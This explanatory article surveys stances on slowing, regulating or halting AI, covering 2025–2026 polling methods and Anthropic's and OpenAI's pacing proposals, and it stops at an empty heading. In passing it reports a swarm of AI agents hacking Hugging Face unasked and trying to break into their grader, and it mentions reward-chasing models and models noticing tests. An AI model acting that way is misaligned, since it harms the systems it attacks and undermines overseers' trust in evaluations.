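# Public stances on AI: opposition to the pace of development and opposition to AI as such

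## What people may be opposing when they oppose AI

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) can mean several things. Some people think companies are developing AI too fast. Others want binding rules for it, or a halt to only the most powerful systems. Some object to particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or chatbots sold as companions, and some would rather nobody built or used AI at all. A person can hold any of the other views without opposing all AI. Most of the survey evidence on these views is American or British and dates from 2025 and 2026.

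Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, New Mexico, thinks AI is "wonderful for certain applications". She also expects people to overuse it, lose personal connections and grow lazy because they no longer look things up for themselves. She is quoted in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an October 2026 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times about a national survey. Whether Opp is for or against AI depends on what she is asked. The survey's headline question was about speed, but Opp says "the speed doesn't really bother me".

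The public debate about slowing or stopping AI took its present shape in under four years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By September 2026 several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown themselves, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported. AI then became an issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, partly because of disputes over data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on.

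### Two questions that sort an objection

A person who opposes AI may oppose the speed of development, a class of systems, a particular use, or all AI. The class that campaigners usually have in mind is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The systems that meet this definition change over time. GPT-4 met it in March 2023, but a limit fixed at GPT-4's level would now cover models that people use every day. Superintelligence is beyond the current frontier, so a person can want it prohibited without objecting to any product now on sale.

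People who oppose AI also differ on what would lift their objection. Better rules would satisfy some, others want proof of safety or public consent, and some would object under any conditions. The terms "pause" and "ban" reflect this difference. A pause is a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems, and it ends when developers or governments meet stated conditions. A ban has no planned end and can cover one use, one class of systems or the whole technology.

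The 2025 statement falls somewhere between the two. Its signatories want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, denies that it is a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell has a point, but the prohibition would put the burden of proof on those who want to lift it, whereas a fixed-term pause would expire unless someone extended it.

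Classifying an objection to AI requires knowing both what the person thinks should stop and what would satisfy them. Two people may each want companies to stop training frontier models, one until outside auditors approve the safety tests and the other permanently. Asking only what should stop would group them together. Asking only what would satisfy them could group a person who wants AI slowed until the law catches up with one who likes the present speed and only wants the law, since better rules might satisfy both. The two questions yield five positions, and people who accept the pace or want it faster hold two more.

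| Position | What should stop | What would lift the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The present speed of development or introduction | Time for laws, safety research or society to catch up |
| Regulate | Development and use without binding rules | Binding rules and oversight, at whatever speed |
| Halt the frontier | Training of the most capable systems, or work toward superintelligence | Proof of safety; for some people, public consent as well |
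| Ban certain uses | Named applications, such as autonomous weapons or AI companions | Often nothing for that use; other uses may continue |
| Reject AI | All building and use of AI | Nothing |
| Content with the pace | Nothing | There is no objection to the pace |
| More speed | Rules and shortages that hold AI back | There is no objection to AI |

Opp is hard to classify. She dislikes the overuse of AI, rather than its pace or a particular product, and users seem better placed than legislators to remedy that. If asked only about pace, she would probably count as content. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press also interviewed, is easier to classify. She uses AI to prepare assignments and tests, and she wants regulation to protect children and privacy. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, but he asks for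 nothing in his quoted remarks and expects AI to evolve whatever he does. All three would be counted as having concerns about AI, but only Stewart wants the government to act on hers.

The first five rows can't be ranked from mild to severe opposition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, one of the signatories Hardin quotes, wants rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases but thinks it immoral to create superintelligent machines. He is stricter than advocates of a general slowdown about superintelligence and more permissive about other AI. Someone else might want all AI development to slow down but none of it to be prohibited.

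Many people seem to want AI development to slow down while still wanting what AI could provide. In September 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents leaned toward slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. These views can be consistent, since a country can slow down and keep its lead if its rival also slows down or if the lead is large enough, though some respondents may be contradicting themselves.

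People can also make the same demand for different reasons. The company leaders who asked for a slowdown in 2026 wanted to give government regulation time to catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their objection to the pace should weaken once good rules exist. The same rules would be much less help to a worker who objects to the pace because retraining takes years.

People who want AI development to continue at its present pace or speed up do not necessarily think AI is harmless. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because it might give China an advantage. *Free AI* (2026), a column in the conservative American outlet PJ Media, agrees with Trump and adds that earlier predictions of mass unemployment from automation proved wrong. It also grants that AI might turn on humans and will eliminate some jobs.

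The same column shows how one label can cover many demands. It quotes the author Alex Epstein on the errors of "the anti-AI movement". Around that quotation, the columnist answers street protesters who shout that AI must stop or everyone will die, people worried about the water and electricity that data centers consume, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders. It is unclear how many of them Epstein would include. The protesters' slogan sets no limit on what should stop. Recycled water and stable electricity prices might satisfy the people worried about data centers. Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators, international coordination and federal regulation, and runs a company that builds frontier AI. Sanders, according to the columnist, demands half ownership for the government, which would not stop anything.

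People's own use of AI is a poor guide to what they oppose. Abstention is a personal decision to avoid or limit using AI, and like abstention from alcohol, it need not include a wish to prohibit it for others. When people abstain together to put pressure on companies, they are holding a boycott. Stewart shows that people can use AI regularly and still support regulating it. Someone can also wish AI away without demanding its abolition, because abolition looks impossible. Cecile, a programmer, takes this position in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), an essay addressed to friends who hate AI. Cecile shares some of their urge to uninvent or boycott it but argues that neither will work. One personal essay doesn't show how many people think this way.

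*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people by their beliefs about AI instead of their demands, using a chart with two axes. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take bottlenecks, the human and organizational obstacles that delay a new technology's effects. The chart places many AI chief executives in the corner for technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. It is useful for understanding what people expect but less useful for working out what they want, because someone who believes superintelligence would overwhelm existing institutions may want to build it first or to prohibit it.

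Sorting by demands has its own weakness, because it relies on asking people what would lift their objection, and they may not know. Someone who asks for proof of safety might receive it and then discover a further objection about jobs or human dignity. Identifying consequence-insensitive opposition, which people say would remain even if AI proved safe and beneficial, also depends on people predicting their own views. Conditions can also be so demanding or vague that a temporary halt becomes permanent in practice. For instance, the signatories of the 2025 statement asked for strong public support without specifying how much would count as strong.

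### How a representative survey works

Estimates of how many people hold each position come mostly from surveys, in which pollsters question a few thousand people or fewer to draw conclusions about a whole country. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the procedure for a July 2026 poll. AP-NORC is a joint center of the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. NORC first selects households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, so that each listed household has a known chance of selection. It invites them to join a standing panel by mail, email, telephone and personal visits, then draws panel members at random for each poll. Statisticians weight the answers so that if the sample contains too few young adults, for example, each one counts for a little more. The July weights covered age, gender, region, race and ethnicity,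 education and the 2024 presidential vote. Some polling firms, including YouGov, use panels of volunteers instead of a random draw and depend more heavily on weighting.

The margin of error measures how far a poll's result may differ from the true share because the pollster questioned only a sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The figure 1.96 corresponds to a confidence level of 95%, which means that if the pollster repeated the survey a hundred times with fresh samples, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true share. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. For the 1,165 respondents of the July poll, the formula gives a widest margin of 2.9 percentage points, but AP-NORC reports 3.7 because unequal weights make a sample less precise. The poll was about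 as precise as a simple random sample of 700 people.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the survey behind Opp's interview, had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% called the pace too fast, which implies a true share of roughly 61% to 67%. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes another American survey from that September, with 5,193 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points. Subgroups have wider margins. In the July poll they were 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, which implies a margin of about 8 points on any difference between the parties, so a five-point gap could easily be chance.

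Sampling error may not be the largest source of error in surveys of attitudes to AI. Most people pollsters approach never take part. The cumulative response rate, which accounts for refusals at every stage from recruitment onward, was 7.4% for AP-NORC's July poll and 3% for Pew's survey. Weighting corrects for traits that pollsters measure, such as age and education, but not for differences in distrust of technology among people of the same age and education. More than nine in ten respondents in both surveys answered online. If people who reject AI also tend to avoid online panels, surveys will undercount them, but the figures from these two surveys can't show whether they do.

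Careless answers have the opposite effect, especially in small groups, where a handful of people clicking at random can noticeably inflate the total. NORC discarded 83 interviews in July because the respondents had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer down every grid. The wording and order of questions also affect results, as Fox News notes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, its report on a December 2025 poll. The pollsters asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, which would have told them little about opposition to AI as such.

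## Slowing AI down, or regulating it at its present speed

People who want AI to slow down and people who only want it regulated ask for many of the same things, such as outside audits, but they disagree about timing. Advocates of a slowdown think good rules will come too late unless development slows. Those who only want regulation think lawmakers can write the rules while development continues at its present speed, or that a delay would do more harm than good.

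### The case for slowing down

AI's abilities grow from month to month, but a law can take years to pass and a worker may need years to retrain. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Some legislators agree, including Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who has said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI, according to The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*.

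Safety methods also lag behind AI development. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky expected that research alone could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of AI's dangers.

A slowdown helps only if safety researchers can use the extra time. In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, which left researchers little to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that researchers can now observe dangerous behavior directly, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure.

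Two developments persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the same period, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

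Some harms would be permanent. Legislators can repeal a bad law and a company can withdraw a bad product, but nobody can undo a pandemic. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, thinks there is a substantial chance that viruses designed with AI will kill most people within a decade or two, and that nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough. The argument from permanent harm has a simple form. Suppose a delay would cost society benefits worth *B* and would lower the probability of an irreversible loss *L* by Δ*p*. The delay is worth having if

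Δ*p* × *L* > *B*.

In 2023, Amodei objected, in effect, that Δ*p* was close to zero. People who expect AI to cure diseases think *B* is large, and those who worry about China think Δ*p* could be negative, since a less careful country might build dangerous systems first. If *L* is human extinction, even a tiny Δ*p* seems to justify a long delay. That makes the argument powerful, but it is hard to trust because nobody can measure Δ*p*.

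The argument from consent is that companies are changing other people's work, schooling and security without having asked them. It does not depend on how likely a disaster is. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. Critics can fairly reply that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, and that patients waiting for a cure have not consented to a delay. Consent seems to matter most where companies impose a grave risk on people who cannot avoid it by not using their products.

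Companies that accept all this may still not slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that described intense pressure on each company and country not to be the one that slows down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not for a change of pace at that time. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

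### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November 2026

Both companies published proposals on November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks the industry should slow down enough to get through what he considers the most dangerous period.

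Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the safeguards still fall short in January. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says in a passage in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* that no security incident prompted the delay.

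Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though security and safety research is exempt. This gives human researchers some time to examine the model before using it to build the next one.

Amodei wants Congress to impose stricter versions of these measures on every frontier company. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. If a model's safeguards did not match its abilities, the government could block its training or use. Mowshowitz,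 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions, that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In its model, delaying the pretraining run postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this delay. The effect is probably small because other research continues, and much of the improvement in later models comes from that research.

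Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model. If companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The AI Futures Project has little reason to overrate Amodei's measures, since it wants a much longer delay than he does and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China.

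The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters may both be right. A company can give up much of its lead while the world gains hardly any time, because its competitors keep going.

Outsiders can't easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic itself also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The blogger accepts that some part of the schedule moved, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement would carry legal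 risk. Evaluators inside the company could verify more, but Mowshowitz finds that the AI companies have so far not given them the full access they promised.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, ask AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On this view, limits would still be needed after alignment was solved, whereas Amodei argues for slowing down mostly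 to allow time to solve it.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, without knowing whether its competitors were following comparable standards. Shared standards would address that problem, but OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes these gaps and says the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI would rely on an agreement among companies, while Anthropic would rely on law.

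### Perplexity as a speed limit

Any limit on AI's abilities needs a measure of them. OpenAI favors perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* words is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. (In practice models work with words and fragments of words.) A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to compare their models on this measure and base safety standards on it, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported. It has one clear advantage over counting the computing power used in training. Companies keep finding ways to get better models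 from the same computing power, and perplexity registers those gains when they occur in pretraining.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's own figures. He doubts that perplexity can serve as the basis for a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

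IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures behind this objection. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what finished models can do.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
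| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses were nearly equal, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once a limit depends on it. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining got lower scores for misaligned behavior in automated tests. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan warns that the lower scores may partly reflect newer models being better at noticing when they are being tested.

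Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the main objection to using perplexity does not depend on trusting Anthropic. According to Diario TI, Pachocki has conceded that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI also proposes to use it with other evaluations, and Kaplan's argument is much weaker against a combined standard. Kaplan prefers a mixture that includes tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a wait before internal use. A mixture is harder to game, but companies would find it harder to agree on a single limit for all of them.

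### Rules without a general slowdown

Kapoor and colleagues start from the same gap between fast technology and slow institutions, but they expect AI to transform society at a rate that depends more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to test it on its own patients, retrain staff and decide who is liable for errors. If most uses of AI require steps like these, institutions have some time to adapt even while the models improve quickly.

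Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They want many kinds of defense, of which alignment is only one, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A bank that can survive an AI-assisted cyberattack is safer whether the attacker uses a current model or a later one. A slowdown at American companies would do little to protect the bank from a model trained elsewhere.

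Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider transformative. They call AI "normal" to contrast their view with visions of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

The argument is persuasive for hospitals, schools and courts, but less so for AI companies. A company that uses its own model to do AI research has no customer to convince and few procedures to change, so the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere give little protection against recursive self-improvement. Criminals also don't have to wait for staff training before they use AI. The attack on Hugging Face happened without any outside organization having adopted the agents responsible. Kapoor and colleagues say society needs more evidence about the prospects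 of recursive self-improvement, among other things, which leaves room for a slowdown if that evidence is worrying.

Karnofsky suggested that risk management could keep up with AI development if companies and policymakers treated safety rules the way software firms treat early products. A company would make a rough commitment, such as adding a certain protection if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, and revise it as problems appeared. Policymakers would encourage constant revision instead of writing detailed rules at once or waiting for the science to mature. This approach works well when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, but poorly when the first clear sign of a danger is a catastrophe.

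Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take a middle position. They stress that slower progress could mean later cures and less abundance, and they don't think the case for slowing down is settled. But they think the government will need to be able to act if companies come close to automating AI research and this proves as risky as many of the companies' employees fear. They therefore recommend policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

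Some supporters of regulation object to the way advocates of a slowdown talk about AI. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how language affects public understanding, argues in The Contrarian that describing AI as unstoppable makes regulation seem pointless. Its researchers prefer to describe AI as a product that companies make and laws can govern. One of their examples is Senator Van Hollen's glacier comparison, which he meant as a warning that Congress must hurry, though a listener could as easily conclude that Congress has already lost.

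### The case for keeping or raising the speed

Delay would harm people too. Amodei himself expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would mean the deaths of people who would have been among the first to benefit. Delay would also postpone faster economic growth, which would matter most to people who have little now.

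Effective accelerationism, often shortened to e/acc, is a movement that formed on social media in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founders, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon, see the growth of intelligence and energy use as a continuation of physical and biological evolution. They trust competition to correct mistakes better than regulators could. The investor Marc Andreessen made a related moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was slowed down. His argument assumes that faster AI would save more people than it killed, which the two sides disagree about.

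Some of AI's benefits come from using existing models, and a slowdown at the frontier would not take these away. Albergotti, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, thinks present models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, provided companies built enough data centers to run them. Kapoor and colleagues expect organizations to take years to absorb each advance. If so, a slower frontier would delay fewer benefits than it first appears to. The exception would be discoveries that only a more capable model could make, which may well include some cures.

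The most influential argument in Washington for developing AI quickly is competition with China. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins" AI wins altogether, according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). On this view, a country with a decisive lead in AI would dominate others militarily and economically, so the United States must not slow down while China continues.

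The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of an AI race between two countries, from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Each country chooses whether to race or pause. The choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much harm losing control of AI would do, and how sure the countries are that there is a prize at all. Depending on the conditions, both pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The greater the winner's advantage, the fewer the conditions in which an agreement is rational, so a president who says that the winner takes everything is describing the case in which agreement is hardest.

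Amodei's answer is to keep China behind with export controls on advanced chips while American companies slow down. The newspaper objects that in the Leuven model a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and restricting its chips does not make it more afraid. The controls may also make cooperation harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which dismissed the September proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and hold back Chinese AI.

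The risk of a slowdown depends largely on the size of the American lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to make the China objection weak. Lifland thinks it is much too short for the many years of slowdown that would make the risks from AI very small, and concludes that the United States must try hard for an international agreement. A lead of several months could cover a six-week delay or one waiting period without an agreement. So the China objection is much stronger against a delay of years than against anything Anthropic proposed for itself.

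Opponents of a slowdown also question the motives of the companies that ask for one. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of its own regulation, often to keep competitors out. Albergotti judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that favor them, so the content of the rules is better evidence. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic's legislative framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Small competitors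 would be exempt, so the framework does not look like a plan to shut them out.

### What polls on regulation can settle

Majorities in the United States and Britain, the two countries with the most polling, want more regulation. In a Rutgers poll of August 2026, 59% favored strict regulation of AI and 25% minimal regulation. In an Annenberg survey from June and July 2026, 68% said the government does too little about AI. The UK AI Compass survey found that 85% want stronger laws and 78% want powers to investigate and halt risky AI systems.

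None of these figures shows that people want slower development, since someone who supports strict rules may like the present speed. "Strict" is also vague. One respondent may be thinking of a ban on dangerous models, and another of a fine for leaking personal data. The British question about halting risky systems is the most relevant to the dispute over pace, because a power to halt them could slow development. But a person can support that power while expecting that the government will seldom need it.

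The British survey also found that 80% distrust the government's ability to control AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 65% both want stronger laws and doubt that the government can control AI (85 + 80 − 100). These views can be compatible. Some people may think the present government controls AI badly because the laws are weak. Others may expect even strong laws to fail, which would give them a reason to prefer a slowdown to regulation alone. The percentages do not show how many people are in each group.

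### Do strict rules slow development?

Whether regulation slows AI depends on what the rules require. Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. This would take staff time but would not stop anyone from training a model. A waiting period does stop some research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI by two to five months, which suggests that one strict rule could slow AI noticeably without amounting to a pause. That estimate is a forecast from a model, though, and laws that restrict frontier training are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on the pace.

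Companies' own restraint offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months, as Tech Trenches reported. The company also warned investors in its share filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Both statements concern the competitive position of a single company. A law that bound every American company would remove most of that disadvantage at home, but it would slow the whole American industry and so affect the pace more than any company acting alone.

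Some rules would slow AI development only if safety research fell behind. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both want progress beyond certain levels of capability to depend on proof of adequate safeguards. People on both sides of the dispute over slowing AI down could support such a rule.

Lifland supports giving the government the power to block a model, but expects unavoidable disputes over when to use it, because the science of assessing risk is still poor. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may devote to AI research, since officials can measure computing power more easily than they can judge safety. Loose enforcement of any such law would leave the pace of development unchanged, and Mowshowitz worries that companies could meet a reporting requirement only on paper. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework for California's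 law and another that it follows.

### Can rules catch up without a delay?

Changes in Anthropic's proposals show how quickly AI rules can go out of date. The company used to support mainly transparency laws, such as California's SB 53. According to The Decoder, in June 2026 it called for compulsory testing and a government power to block models, because the disruption its Claude Mythos Preview caused in cybersecurity had convinced it that disclosure was no longer enough. Five months later it also wanted waiting periods. A legislature that returns to the subject every few years is likely to fall behind if a company with inside knowledge of the technology revises its ideas this often.

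Thresholds based on computing power have the same weakness. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, many of them much less. A rule that applied only above the threshold would miss them, even though some are among the most capable models. Anthropic's June framework sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, provides for a review at least once a year, and would eventually replace computing power with tests of what models can do.

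Legislatures can reduce the lag between AI development and regulation by leaving details to an agency. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period without a new vote in Congress, and it could adjust thresholds in the same way. Rules could then keep up with the technology at its present speed, if the agency had enough skilled staff and access to information inside the companies. Congress would have to create those powers first. The Business Times reported that the Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, but passing a bill and staffing an agency would still take time.

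Whether that is soon enough depends on the harm. Legislators can respond to fraud, loss of privacy or unfair hiring after the first cases appear, because the damage usually comes in many separate instances and courts can compensate some victims. Regulating these harms at the present speed of development is imperfect but workable. A sudden acceleration of AI research inside a few companies would leave much less time to respond. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for a dangerous swarm is even roughly correct, only powers already in place, or a delay that companies had already begun, would help much.

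## Halting the most powerful systems and keeping the rest

Some campaigners want to ban the most powerful AI systems and leave nearly all other AI alone. A person can hold this position while using a chatbot every day and hoping that AI will discover new drugs. It differs from support for a general slowdown, because delaying superintelligence by a few years would not satisfy these campaigners. Their definitions of which systems to ban vary widely.

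### The 2023 letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. The letter's reasons included AI-generated propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over society. It also called for independent audits, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and public funding for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

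The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research and development, or to the use of systems already on the market.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased algorithms, and other AI ethics researchers called the letter sensationalist and said it emphasized a science-fiction future over the harm AI was already doing. The signatories had not ignored the present entirely, since they mentioned propaganda and jobs. But the critics were right about the remedy, because the exemption for less powerful systems would have let a biased hiring program keep running unchanged during a six-month pause on successors to GPT-4.

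PauseAI, a campaign group founded two months after the letter, answers this complaint in its *Core Positions*. The group accepts that disinformation, bias and job losses are real and argues that the speed of AI development makes them worse. That is plausible for disinformation, which better models make cheaper to produce and more convincing. It is less plausible for bias, since a simple, old program can discriminate too.

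Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was too weak. He wanted an indefinite halt because he thought alignment might take decades. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No pause followed, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

### The 2025 statement

In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is both broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

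The statement calls for a prohibition with no end date, which makes it stricter than the letter, but it covers fewer systems. Companies could still train models far beyond GPT-4, as long as none of them was superintelligent. The institute also expects benefits from the AI that would still be allowed. Hardin reports that its announcement describes AI tools that could feed a "pro-human AI renaissance" and help solve humanity's most pressing problems.

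A ban on superintelligence has to apply before superintelligence exists, and developers can't be sure in advance how capable a model will be. A workable ban therefore has to set its threshold somewhere below superintelligence, and a lower threshold covers a larger share of ordinary AI.

### What four campaign groups would stop

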